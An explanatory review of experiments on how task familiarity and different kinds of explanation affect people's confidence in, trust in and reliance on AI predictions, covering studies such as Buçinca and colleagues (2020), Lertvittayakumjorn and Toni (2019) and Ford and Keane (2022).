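# How task familiarity and common-sense explanations affect people's confidence in AI predictions

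## What the experiments measure

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems make predictions, such as a label for a text, a diagnosis for a scan, or an answer to a factual question. People then have to decide how much to believe them. Researchers in human-computer interaction study that decision in controlled experiments. They show people a series of predictions, some of them wrong, and record which ones people accept and how confident they feel. Much of this work concerns explanations, because developers often add them to predictions in the hope of helping people notice mistakes.

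Some predictions are easier for a reader to check than others. Suppose one system labels a film review negative, and the review describes the plot as lifeless and the ending as a relief. A reader who has read hundreds of similar reviews can check the label in a few seconds. Another system predicts that lodgepole pine covers a plot of land, and the reader sees the plot's elevation, slope and distance from the nearest stream. Unless the reader is a forester, they will not know whether an elevation of 2,900 metres makes lodgepole pine more or less likely. An explanation that elevation counted most towards the prediction hardly helps, because the reader has no expectation to compare it with. Even a forester may not be able to identify the species from these three measurements.

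### Confidence, trust and reliance

Confidence is how sure a person says they are that a prediction, or their own judgement of it, is correct. People can feel sure of their own choice and still doubt the AI's, so some experimenters ask about both. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants choose an option and rate their confidence in that choice from 0 to 100. After seeing the AI's recommendation, they rate their confidence in it on the same scale.

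Trust is a person's reported willingness to depend on the AI system. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, often given only after the last task. The score therefore reflects the person's opinion of the system as a whole and cannot show which of its answers they believed.

Reliance is what a person does with the AI's answer. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. However, it also counts people as relying on the AI when they would have given the same answer without help. The switch rate avoids this by counting only cases in which the person first disagreed with the AI and then changed their answer to match, but it requires people to answer before they see the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 of them asked people to answer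 first.

Neither rate accounts for whether the AI was right. Overreliance is accepting wrong AI answers, and underreliance is rejecting correct ones. Discrimination is the ability to accept the correct answers and reject the wrong ones. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions and examined the cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. They showed some discrimination, but not much, and they rejected most of the correct advice.

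### Accepting more without discriminating better

A hypothetical example illustrates the difference between acceptance, which is how often a person accepts the AI's answers, and discrimination, which is how well they tell correct answers from wrong ones. A person judges 100 AI answers to yes-or-no questions without explanations, then a matched set of 100 with explanations. In each set, 50 answers are correct and 50 are wrong. Rejecting a wrong answer counts as a right decision because the only other option is the correct answer.

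| | Correct answers accepted (of 50) | Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | All answers accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 30 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| With explanations | 40 | 20 | 60 | 70 |

When given explanations, the person accepts 20 more answers, an increase of 50%. Half of these additional answers are correct and half are wrong. Overreliance doubles, and the number of right decisions does not change.

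Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure how well a person discriminates between correct and wrong answers separately from how readily they accept answers in general. H is the share of correct answers the person accepts, F is the share of wrong answers they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F). The general leaning towards or away from acceptance is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where a negative value means a leaning towards acceptance. In the example, d′ is about 1.1 in both rows, while c changes from +0.29 to −0.29.

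Accuracy alone can hide the same thing. Suppose the AI had been right on 80 of the 100 answers and the person had accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before. The person's correct decisions would then rise from 64 to 76, only because they now accept more answers from a system that is usually right. An experimenter who reported only accuracy might credit the explanations with helping people spot errors.

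Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found much the same pattern with real participants. They gave 308 people hard factual questions along with answers from a language model. Adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. People accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. The direction of the change is therefore more useful than the percentages themselves, which will not carry over to easier questions.

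*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in people's confidence. Participants read a language model's answer and estimated the probability that it was correct. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored about 0.59 to 0.60 with the models' ordinary explanations, while the models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase expressing a level of confidence. The models tested, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, are now several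 generations old.

### Kinds of explanation

A feature-based explanation shows which words or input values counted for or against a prediction. For the film review, it might highlight "lifeless"; for the plot of land, it might list elevation with a large positive weight. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to produce such weights. One is to delete or mask each word in turn and measure how much the model's output changes. An example-based explanation shows similar cases from the training data, such as four other reviews that people had labelled negative. A free-text explanation gives reasons in sentences, and language models usually supply one without being asked. Sun distinguishes free-text explanations, which justify an answer, from chain-of-thought reasoning, which is the steps a model writes out before it answers.

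Researchers judge all of these on plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did. An explanation can have one without the other. If the sentiment system had reacted to the director's name, for example, an explanation that highlighted "lifeless" would be plausible but unfaithful. An explanation that highlighted the name would be faithful but look odd, and it would give the reader good reason to doubt the prediction.

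Plausibility also depends on the reader. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which a layperson may find convincing while a doctor sees its faulty reasoning. They consider language models' explanations of their own answers highly plausible but question whether they are faithful. One reason they give is that a model may still predict a sentiment after someone has removed every sentiment-bearing word from the text, so that prediction cannot come from the words an explanation would have pointed to.

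The evidence on whether models' explanations are faithful is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour. For the best-performing models, explanations corrected roughly a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. The explanations therefore carry some information about the model, though far from all of it. Participants in an experiment usually cannot test whether an explanation is faithful, so they respond only to how plausible it is.

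### Familiarity, expertise, difficulty and experience with AI

Task familiarity is how well a person already knows the kind of material or question the AI is judging. Domain expertise is trained knowledge of a field. Most adults are familiar with film reviews, but very few have a forester's expertise in tree cover. The experiments provide much more evidence about everyday familiarity than about expertise, because 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited novices.

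A familiar task can still be hard. Three of the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled consist of online reviews (of beers, books and hotels), a kind of text nearly everyone has read. Without AI help, people were right 88% of the time when they judged whether a book review was positive or negative, but only 51% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when they judged whether a hotel review was genuine or invented by a paid writer. Reading hotel reviews presumably gives little practice at spotting fakes, because readers seldom find out which ones were fake. How much people should rely on the AI also depends on how hard the task is for them. The AI was right on 87% of the hotel reviews, so people would have done better by accepting more of its answers. On the book reviews it was right 84% of the time, slightly less often than the people, and accepting more of its answers would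 not have helped.

Experience with AI tools is also distinct from subject knowledge. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may know nothing about forestry. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with car listings, separately measures expertise about cars, general familiarity with AI and propensity to trust automated systems. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) also distinguish subject knowledge from experience with AI in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. They surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false but plausible statements from ChatGPT. About 5% said they had caught such statements through intuition or common sense. This takes no knowledge of AI, but it works only on subjects where common sense can help.

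### Whether the material is enough

Information sufficiency is whether the material shown to a person contains enough to answer the question. Sometimes the input lacks the necessary information. If two species of pine grow at the same elevation, on the same slopes and equally near water, no one can tell them apart from those three measurements, and no explanation built from them will help. In other cases the input is sufficient but the explanation leaves out a necessary detail. For example, the record might include a soil type that distinguishes the two species, while the explanation mentions only elevation. A person could then check the prediction from the whole record, but not from the explanation alone.

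Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which language models answered questions whose inputs lacked the necessary information, so a fluent answer does not show that the input was complete.

An explanation sometimes contains enough information to refute the answer it supports. Kim and colleagues asked participants whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The wrong answer was yes, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as around 213 million and the continent's as around 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this, and people accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation had one. Adding links to sources also helped when there was no explanation. It lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with correct ones from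 67.2% to 73.4%, although people clicked on a link in only about 28% of those cases.

Specialists in explanation methods also use "sufficiency" in a narrower sense, to mean that a model makes the same prediction when given only the highlighted words. A highlight can be sufficient in this sense without giving a person enough information to judge whether the prediction is correct.

### Two studies in which the measure changed the result

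In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) questioned two common ways of evaluating AI explanations. Researchers often used a proxy task, in which people predict what the AI will decide, even though they were really interested in the decisions people make with its help. They also often asked people which explanations they trusted or preferred, assuming that people would perform better with those explanations.

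A simulated AI answered whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food, using 24 photographs, and was correct on three quarters of them. Its explanation was either example-based, showing four photographs of plates it treated as similar, or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. They trusted the AI slightly more with the similar plates (3.55 out of 5, against 3.40 with the ingredient lists), and 62% said they would rather use that version.

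A separate group of 102 people then made the real decision, and the preference reversed. Trust was now 3.68 with ingredient lists and 3.44 with similar plates. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, so these two measures alone would have favored the ingredient lists. But Buçinca and colleagues also found that people followed more of the AI's mistakes with ingredient lists, the explanation they trusted more. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% of the time with similar plates.

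A possible reason is that photographs can make the AI's errors easy to see. For example, the AI mistook churros with chocolate sauce for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the mistake is easy to see when photographs of fries appear beside a photograph of churros. The study is small by current standards. In the real task, 65 people saw explanations, and the comparison groups had 18 and 19 people. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

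An experiment's procedure can affect its results as much as the choice of measure. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 300 people to imagine working in a university support office and to judge from students' records who would graduate and who would drop out. The records were informative enough for simple machine-learning models to classify more than 95% of them correctly. People who answered before seeing any advice were right 67% of the time. The researchers scripted the AI's answers, 11 right and 4 wrong, to keep its accuracy near the human level. Half the participants saw the AI's answer at once, and half had to give their own first. Within each half, some also saw a feature-based explanation, which listed the three facts about the student that best fit the prediction.

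Trust was higher with explanations only among people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Their trust scores were 3.34 out of 5 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among people who saw the AI's answer immediately, the scores were 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. These differences are small but in opposite directions, so a study that used only one procedure would have missed the contrast.

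Answering first also increased overreliance, multiplying the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 1.6. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found the opposite in 2021, and many designers have since treated a required first answer as a safeguard. The new result does not overturn the earlier one, because it rests on four wrong answers in an imaginary office with nothing at stake. But most experiments in this field ask for a first answer in order to measure switching, and the new result makes it risky to assume that this method is neutral.

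Spillner and colleagues also compared how much people said they trusted the AI with how much they relied on it. Participants who rated their own knowledge of the subject higher reported more trust but did not rely on the AI more. Across all participants, trust scores and agreement with the AI correlated at only 0.25, so trust scores account for about 6% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI.

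## Judging a text classifier on product reviews and scientific abstracts

In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) aimed to find out which methods of explaining a prediction help people, and for what purpose. They ran the same three experiments on product reviews and abstracts of physics papers. Their results also look like a test of task familiarity, because most adults have read far more product reviews than physics abstracts.

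One neural network labelled Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, with about 90% accuracy. Another of the same design sorted abstracts from the arXiv preprint archive into computer science, mathematics or physics, with about 94% accuracy. Both were tiny by current standards. Each scanned the text with filters two, three or four words wide, kept each filter's strongest response, and used those responses to calculate a probability for each class.

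For the reviews, the researchers hired 367 workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, and three workers answered each question. The abstracts required background knowledge, so they recruited 121 graduates and postgraduate students in computer science, mathematics, physics and engineering, and one person answered each question. Each experiment used 100 texts from each dataset. The network had misclassified half of these texts, a far higher share than it would in ordinary use.

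All nine explanation methods pick out short extracts from the text. LIME makes thousands of copies of the text with words missing, records the network's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to estimate how much each word affected the prediction. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score for the predicted class and passes it back through the network's layers, dividing it among the words. DeepLIFT does the same with the difference between that score and the score for a blank input. The researchers tried LRP and DeepLIFT with single words and with phrases of two to four words.

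They also built two methods. Grad-CAM-Text multiplies each filter's response by how steeply the class score rises with it, then shows the phrases with the highest totals. The other trains decision trees to imitate the network's final layers and shows the phrases the trees used. Two baseline methods picked words or phrases at random.

### How answers became scores

Judges chose an answer and stated whether they were confident in it. The explanation method gained 1 point for a right answer if the judge was confident and 0.5 if not, and lost the same amounts for a wrong answer. In two of the experiments, judges could also state no preference, which scored 0.

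In one Amazon review, the buyer of a hip-hop CD complained that the listed songs were not on the disc but called the other songs good. The review is labeled positive in the dataset, but the network predicted negative. LIME's three strongest words for that prediction were "not", "bought" and "3". Suppose three workers see only those words and guess the class. One answers negative with confidence (+1), one negative without confidence (+0.5), and one positive without confidence (−0.5). LIME's score for this review is (1 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 3, or 0.33. The score is above zero because the guessing experiment measures agreement with the network's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. Scored against the review's true label, the same answers would give −0.33.

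The scores combine correctness with confidence, so they cannot show how sure people felt. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone was right but unsure, or that everyone was sure and three quarters were right. Scores from guessing also depend on the number of classes. A confident judge who guesses blindly averages 0 with two classes and 1/3 − 2/3, or −0.33, with three, so the same score is further above chance on the abstracts than on the reviews.

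### Telling a better network from a worse one

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni trained a worse network for each dataset. They trained the one for reviews for a single pass through the data, instead of the eight used for the good network. They trained the one for abstracts on only one subfield of each science, such as quantum physics. Each was about nine percentage points less accurate than its better counterpart. Judges saw a text, the class that both networks had predicted, and the three extracts that contributed most to each network's prediction. They then chose the network they found more reasonable.

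On the reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlighting. The highest average score was 0.07, and workers who answered the same question barely agreed with one another. On the abstracts, phrases from LRP scored 0.24 and phrases from DeepLIFT 0.22 when both networks had classified the text correctly. When both were wrong, the same methods scored −0.01 and −0.10.

Judges also responded to features of the display unrelated to the network's quality. Given two explanations of similar quality, they tended to prefer the one with more extracts. This put the decision trees at a disadvantage, because the tree for the better network usually extracted only a few relevant phrases. On correctly classified abstracts, the trees scored −0.22, meaning judges leaned towards the worse network. Some participants also said they marked down oddly placed highlights, such as one that ran across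 the end of a sentence.

### Guessing the class from a few words

Next, the researchers hid the text and asked judges to guess its class from only the top three extracts. The experiment covered only predictions to which the network had assigned a probability above 0.9.

| Method | Reviews, network right | Reviews, network wrong | Abstracts, network right | Abstracts, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
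| Random words | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Random phrases | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| LIME (words) | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| LRP (words) | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| LRP (phrases) | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| DeepLIFT (words) | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| DeepLIFT (phrases) | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Grad-CAM-Text (phrases) | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Decision trees (phrases) | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.32 |

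LIME performed best overall on both datasets. It did nearly as well when the network was wrong, so its extracts led many people to the same wrong class as the network. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni count this as a strength, because a convincing explanation of a mistake can help a developer understand it and retrain the network. For someone deciding whether to accept a prediction, it is closer to a weakness, because LIME's words would give them little reason to doubt a wrong answer. LRP's phrases scored lower, but on the reviews their score fell from 0.45 when the network was right to 0.08 when it was wrong, so a reader would have at least some chance of noticing that the evidence was weak.

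Phrases usually worked better than single words for LRP and DeepLIFT, and the researchers recommend showing words from these methods in context. On the abstracts, even random phrases did better (0.29 on average) than the words that LRP and DeepLIFT selected (0.26 each).

### Investigating uncertain predictions

A system might refer low-confidence predictions to a person. To imitate this, the researchers took texts for which the network's highest probability was below 0.7. Judges saw the predicted class, the probabilities, three extracts in favour of the prediction and three against it, but not the text itself. This time the score depended on the true class.

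Since the network was wrong on half of the texts, a judge who always picked its answer with confidence would score 1 on one half, −1 on the other and 0 overall. The scores on the reviews resemble this pattern but are less extreme. With random words, which carry almost no information, judges scored 0.53 when the network was right and −0.43 when it was wrong. With LIME they scored 0.50 and −0.45. People seem to have mostly accepted the predicted class and seldom changed their minds because of the extracts. Every method scored below zero on the network's mistakes, for both reviews and abstracts.

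Workers who judged the same review agreed much more on its class than on how sure they were. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.50 for the chosen class and 0.21 when their stated confidence counted as part of the answer. Part of that drop occurs because including confidence creates more categories.

The extracts could leave out words that changed a review's meaning. One buyer wrote that the handles of a kitchen utensil, apparently a pair of tongs, did not fit comfortably in the hand. LIME's strongest word for a positive label was "comfortably", and Grad-CAM-Text chose "comfortably in my hand". Both extracts omitted the negation, so a reader who saw only the extracts would mistake the complaint for praise, even though the words are familiar.

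LRP's phrases scored best on the abstracts, with 0.60 when the network was right and −0.26 when it was wrong. Random phrases scored 0.29 and −0.25, so LRP helped people confirm correct predictions but did not make mistakes easier to catch on average. It did help with some individual mistakes. For example, the network had labelled one computer science abstract as physics, and LRP's supporting phrases included armed bandits, the Wasserstein distance and policy gradients. The judge confidently chose computer science, although the network had given that class a probability of only 0.07. This correction required knowing that bandit problems and policy gradients are standard topics in machine learning.

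The decision trees gave the best overall score on the reviews, 0.10, and the worst on the abstracts, −0.11. They produced an average of only 2.00 phrases per review and 1.77 per abstract, some of them overlapping. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest this may be too little text for choosing among three sciences, which are more alike than positive and negative reviews. They also think LIME left people undecided because it presented good evidence on both sides as isolated words.

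### What the comparison can say about familiarity

Crowd workers judged the reviews, and people with scientific training judged the abstracts. Each group was suited to its texts, and neither was given material chosen to be unfamiliar. This design reduces differences in familiarity, but a test of familiarity's effect would need to create them. The researchers also did not ask participants how well they knew the material. In the 2026 thesis on varied explanations, Sun did record how well people knew each claim they judged, and found that familiarity had no effect on how often they agreed with the AI.

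Even if the workers knew reviews better than the graduates knew abstracts, the two tasks differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of familiarity. There were two classes of review and three of abstract. The worse networks were bad for different reasons, and a network trained only on quantum physics may be easier to recognize as worse than one trained too briefly. Each score for a review combined three people's answers, while each score for an abstract used only one person's. The texts also varied in length, so three extracts could cover a large part of a short text and very little of a long one.

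The abstracts were also easier for a machine to classify. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that individual keywords are often enough to identify an abstract's subject, while many reviews mix praise with complaints. Decision trees needed more than 5,500 nodes to imitate the network on each class of review, but only 325 to 565 on each class of abstract. The graduates probably benefited from the same keywords, which may be an obstacle for outsiders but are very informative to people who know them. They could learn a good deal about an abstract's field from three random phrases, whereas the crowd workers could learn little from three random phrases in a review about whether the buyer was satisfied.

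Neither dataset had consistently higher scores. When the network was right, most methods scored almost the same on reviews as on abstracts in the guessing experiment. When it was wrong, Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees scored higher on the reviews, and the phrases from LRP and DeepLIFT scored higher on the abstracts. A test of familiarity would have both groups judge both kinds of text, or at least have one group judge both familiar and unfamiliar texts. The study is better evidence about explanation methods than about familiarity, because it tested all nine methods on the same texts with the same pool of judges within each dataset.

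### Film reviews and newsgroup posts

*Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018), from the year before, makes a somewhat fairer comparison. A small neural network labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and assigned posts from internet discussion groups to a group on Christianity or one on atheism. Both tasks had two classes, and crowd workers from the same five English-speaking countries judged both. They saw the whole text with the 10 or 20 most important words highlighted, guessed the network's output, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Five workers judged each item, for a total of 15,300 judgements.

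With random highlights, workers guessed the output correctly for 52% of the film reviews and 62% of the posts. With highlights chosen by saliency, which measures how sensitive the output is to each word, they reached 85% and 79%. Workers seem to do better on the more familiar film reviews once the explanation is good. They scored lower on films with random highlights because Nguyen had deliberately included many of the network's errors, which made up 38% of the film reviews but only 31% of the posts. A worker who read every text correctly and assumed that the network had done the same would have scored 62% on the films and 69% on the posts.

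Familiarity may not explain the better result on films with good highlights. The network had learned accidental patterns from the discussion groups, and Nguyen describes the words highlighted in one post as "not intuitive to lay people". They included "thanks", "question" and "proofs", all more common in the Christianity group. The post came from the atheism group, and workers wrongly guessed that the network had labelled it atheism. The network had also learned accidental patterns from the film data. It associated "quentin" and "clint" with praise, and most workers misjudged a review in which it highlighted those names.

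Confidence changed much less than accuracy. On the film reviews, it averaged 3.40 with random highlights and 3.70 with saliency, while correct guesses rose by 33 percentage points. Confidence was also a poor indicator of accuracy. When ten random words were highlighted in a positive review that the network had misclassified as negative, only 36% of workers guessed the output correctly, with an average confidence of 3.53. For correctly classified positive reviews, 65% guessed correctly, but average confidence was slightly lower, at 3.42.

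Nguyen mainly asked whether automatic tests of an explanation can stand in for human judges. These tests delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and measure the effect on the network. When saliency ranked the words, deleting about 6% of a film review was enough to reverse the average prediction, compared with 22% of a newsgroup post. Nguyen suggests that a few words such as "terrific" can determine a review's sentiment, while the evidence for a topic is spread over more of the text. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found the reverse with their datasets, where topic was the simpler problem, so neither result supports a general rule about reviews and topics.

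Results on the automatic tests matched people's performance only moderately. The correlation between an explanation's deletion score and the share of workers who guessed correctly was at most 0.37, and for some of the newsgroup posts it had the wrong sign. So even a faithful explanation can leave people unable to tell what the classifier predicted.

### Concepts in beer reviews and news

Later researchers tried to make explanations easier to follow by grouping words into concepts. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) built ECO-Concept, a classifier that learns 20 concepts for each task without human labels. A concept is a set of passages from different texts that the classifier treats as expressing the same idea, and the classifier bases its prediction only on how strongly each concept appears. During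 training, the language model GPT-4o summarises each concept from its clearest examples, and a smaller version of GPT-4o uses the summary to mark related passages in other texts. The classifier is then adjusted so that the passages it marks match the smaller model's more closely.

Twenty-four people recruited online were tested on 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles. The classifier predicted whether a beer's overall rating was above 3, and whether an article's topic was business, science and technology, sport or world affairs. The researchers picked these two tasks out of seven because people did worst on them unaided. Participants first classified the texts without an explanation. They then saw an explanation from one of four methods, predicted the model's output and rated their confidence, presumably out of 5 like the study's other ratings.

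| Explanation | Beer: accuracy | Beer: confidence | News: accuracy | News: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

Every explanation raised people's accuracy on both tasks but lowered their confidence on the beer reviews. With Cockatiel, people judging the beer reviews were right 16 percentage points more often but felt less sure. On the news articles, confidence rose slightly with Cockatiel and ECO-Concept and fell with the other two methods. Sun and colleagues attribute the lower confidence under the older methods to confusing explanations, and they conclude that their own method, ECO-Concept, increases trust in the model's predictions. The evidence for that conclusion is weak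 because confidence with ECO-Concept rose by 0.11 on the news articles but fell by 0.07 on the beer reviews, and the experiment measured confidence in single answers, not trust.

The differences between the best methods are also very small. Three people answered each question, which gives 60 answers for each method on each task. ECO-Concept led Cockatiel by one answer on the beer reviews and two on the news articles.

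The comparison with no explanation has other problems. The unexplained round always came first, so people had already read the texts when they saw the explanations. The question also changed from what the text was to what the model would answer. A drop in confidence is unsurprising when people switch from judging a beer review themselves to predicting the output of a model that makes mistakes on 10% to 20% of the sample. The explanations also showed how much each concept counted towards each class, so participants could often read the model's answer off the display without judging whether it was correct.

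Some newer work makes that shortcut harder. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses *counterfactual simulation*, in which a judge sees the model's answer and explanation for one input, then predicts its answer to an altered version. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applied this approach with 28 student volunteers and asked how familiar they were with language models; most were frequent users. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) replaced the human judges with automated ones, which makes testing cheaper but doesn't measure how confident a person would feel.

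In an experiment with bird photographs, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) records separately whether participants identified the bird and whether they predicted the model's answer, since a person can do either without the other. It also reports confidence separately for correct and incorrect answers, which is the most useful refinement for studying confidence. With the study's own explanation method, participants averaged 2.95 on a four-point scale when they were correct and 2.32 when they were not. The averages in the beer and news experiment don't separate correct from incorrect answers, so the lower confidence there might have been mostly on incorrect answers, where it would have been justified.

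## Familiar and unfamiliar handwritten numerals

To isolate the effect of familiarity, Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, had the same people judge both familiar and unfamiliar handwritten digits. They asked 96 native English speakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland whether a neural network had read each digit correctly. Half of the digits were the Arabic numerals that English speakers use every day, and the other half were numerals in Kannada, a language of the Indian state of Karnataka.

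Ford and Keane's experiment varies task familiarity, although they call it domain expertise. English speakers learn their digits as small children, without specialist training. The results may therefore not apply to trained professionals, whom other experiments compare with novices.

### Matching the two sets of digits

The images came from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten Arabic digits, and from Kannada-MNIST, a similar collection in the Kannada script. The two scripts are about equally simple, and most Kannada digits take a single stroke. Ford and Keane trained the same kind of network separately on each collection, and both networks classified about 96% of the digits correctly. Because the networks made so few mistakes, they were run several times to collect enough errors for the experiment.

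They then matched the images using the structural similarity index, which compares two pictures by their patterns of light and dark. They measured how far each digit in the experiment, and each example that would appear beside it, was from the average image of its class (all the handwritten fours, for example). The Arabic and Kannada sets did not differ significantly, so by this measure the Kannada digits were about as unusual for their class as the Arabic ones.

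This matching did not control for how similar different digits look. If two Kannada digits look more alike than any two Arabic ones, even someone who reads Kannada every day would find it hard to notice when one is mistaken for the other. Ford and Keane had no group of Kannada readers, so part of the difference they found could come from the script itself.

Participants judged 42 digits in two blocks, one of 21 Arabic digits and one of 21 Kannada digits. The network had misclassified 9 of the 21 digits in each block, an error rate of 43%, about ten times its usual rate. Before each block, participants saw the average image and the label of each digit, along with a warning that people write the digits in different ways. The order of the blocks varied between participants and did not affect the results.

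Participants saw each digit with the network's reading and an example-based explanation, which showed the three training images closest to the digit. The measure of closeness gave more weight to the features that mattered most to the network. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with the reading, and then how helpful the explanation was. After each block they answered eight questions about their trust in the system and eight about their satisfaction with it.

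### Judging right and wrong readings

| | Arabic, network right | Kannada, network right | Arabic, network wrong | Kannada, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reading (1–5) | 4.80 | 4.26 | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Participants judged the reading correctly | almost 100% | 90% | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of the examples (1–5) | 4.77 | 4.37 | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Seconds per digit | 11.54 | 13.26 | 15.38 | 15.43 |

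Participants rated the network's correct readings of Arabic digits 2.65 points higher than its wrong ones, but the gap was only 1.11 points for Kannada digits. The average rating over all 21 digits was nearly the same in both scripts, about 3.7 for Arabic and 3.8 for Kannada. Unfamiliarity therefore hardly changed how much people agreed with the network overall, but it made them much worse at telling its correct readings from its mistakes.

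To calculate the percentages in the table, Ford and Keane counted a rating of 4 or 5 as identifying the reading as correct, and a 1 or 2 as identifying it as an error. They seem to have left out ratings of 3. With 96 people and 12 correct readings, there should be 1,152 ratings for each script, but the percentages are based on 1,144 for the Arabic digits and 1,097 for the Kannada ones. If the missing ratings were all 3s and counted as failures to recognise a correct reading, the Kannada figure would fall from 90% to 86%.

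The treatment of the middle answers, the 3s, matters more for the network's mistakes. If Ford and Keane excluded them here too, people who took a side on a misread Kannada digit agreed with the network 57% of the time, slightly more often than chance. On that assumption, d′, a measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, is about 3.4 for the Arabic digits and 1.1 for the Kannada ones. If the 57% instead includes people who answered 3, the average rating of 3.15 still implies that at least about half of the 57% chose 4 or 5. Either way, many participants agreed with the mistakes rather than just failing to reject them.

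Ford and Keane interpret the Kannada ratings, which are closer to the middle of the scale, as a sign of uncertainty. They may be right, but they did not ask people how confident they were. An average near 3 can mean that everyone was unsure, or that some people firmly agreed while others firmly disagreed. For the correct Kannada readings, at most 5% of ratings were in the middle.

The helpfulness ratings are a poor guide to whether the examples helped. People rated the examples more helpful for correct Arabic readings than for correct Kannada ones, although they hardly needed help with Arabic digits. Ford and Keane suggest that people find an explanation helpful when the judgement is easy. But for the network's mistakes, the average rating was higher for Kannada (3.71) than for Arabic (3.49), even though the Kannada mistakes were much harder to judge. Ford and Keane report no test of that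 difference, which may be due to chance. A simpler explanation that fits all four averages is that people gave higher helpfulness ratings when they agreed more with the reading. The four columns of the table rank in the same order on both ratings, perhaps because participants gave both on the same page.

Participants took longer to judge correct readings of Kannada digits than of Arabic ones. They spent almost the same time on misreadings in both scripts, but caught far fewer of the Kannada ones. Judgements of misread Kannada digits were the slowest of all, at 15.43 seconds, although Ford and Keane write that people accepted these mistakes quickly. Participants took about two seconds longer over them than over correctly read Kannada digits, so they may have sensed a problem without being able to identify it.

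Trust did not differ significantly between the scripts, possibly because the network seemed similarly accurate on both. At the rates in the table, a typical participant would have counted about seven mistakes among the 21 Arabic digits and about five among the Kannada ones, including one or two that were correct readings. Trust may also have been low from the start. In two earlier experiments with 349 people, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) found that trust in a digit classifier declined once its error rate rose above 4%, and Ford and Keane's participants saw errors at ten times that rate.

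### A group without explanations

Everyone in the experiment saw examples, so the data cannot support either of Ford and Keane's conclusions, that examples helped people judge correct readings of unfamiliar digits and that examples did not help them spot mistakes. People caught 43% of the Kannada mistakes with examples, and they might have caught 30% or 60% without them.

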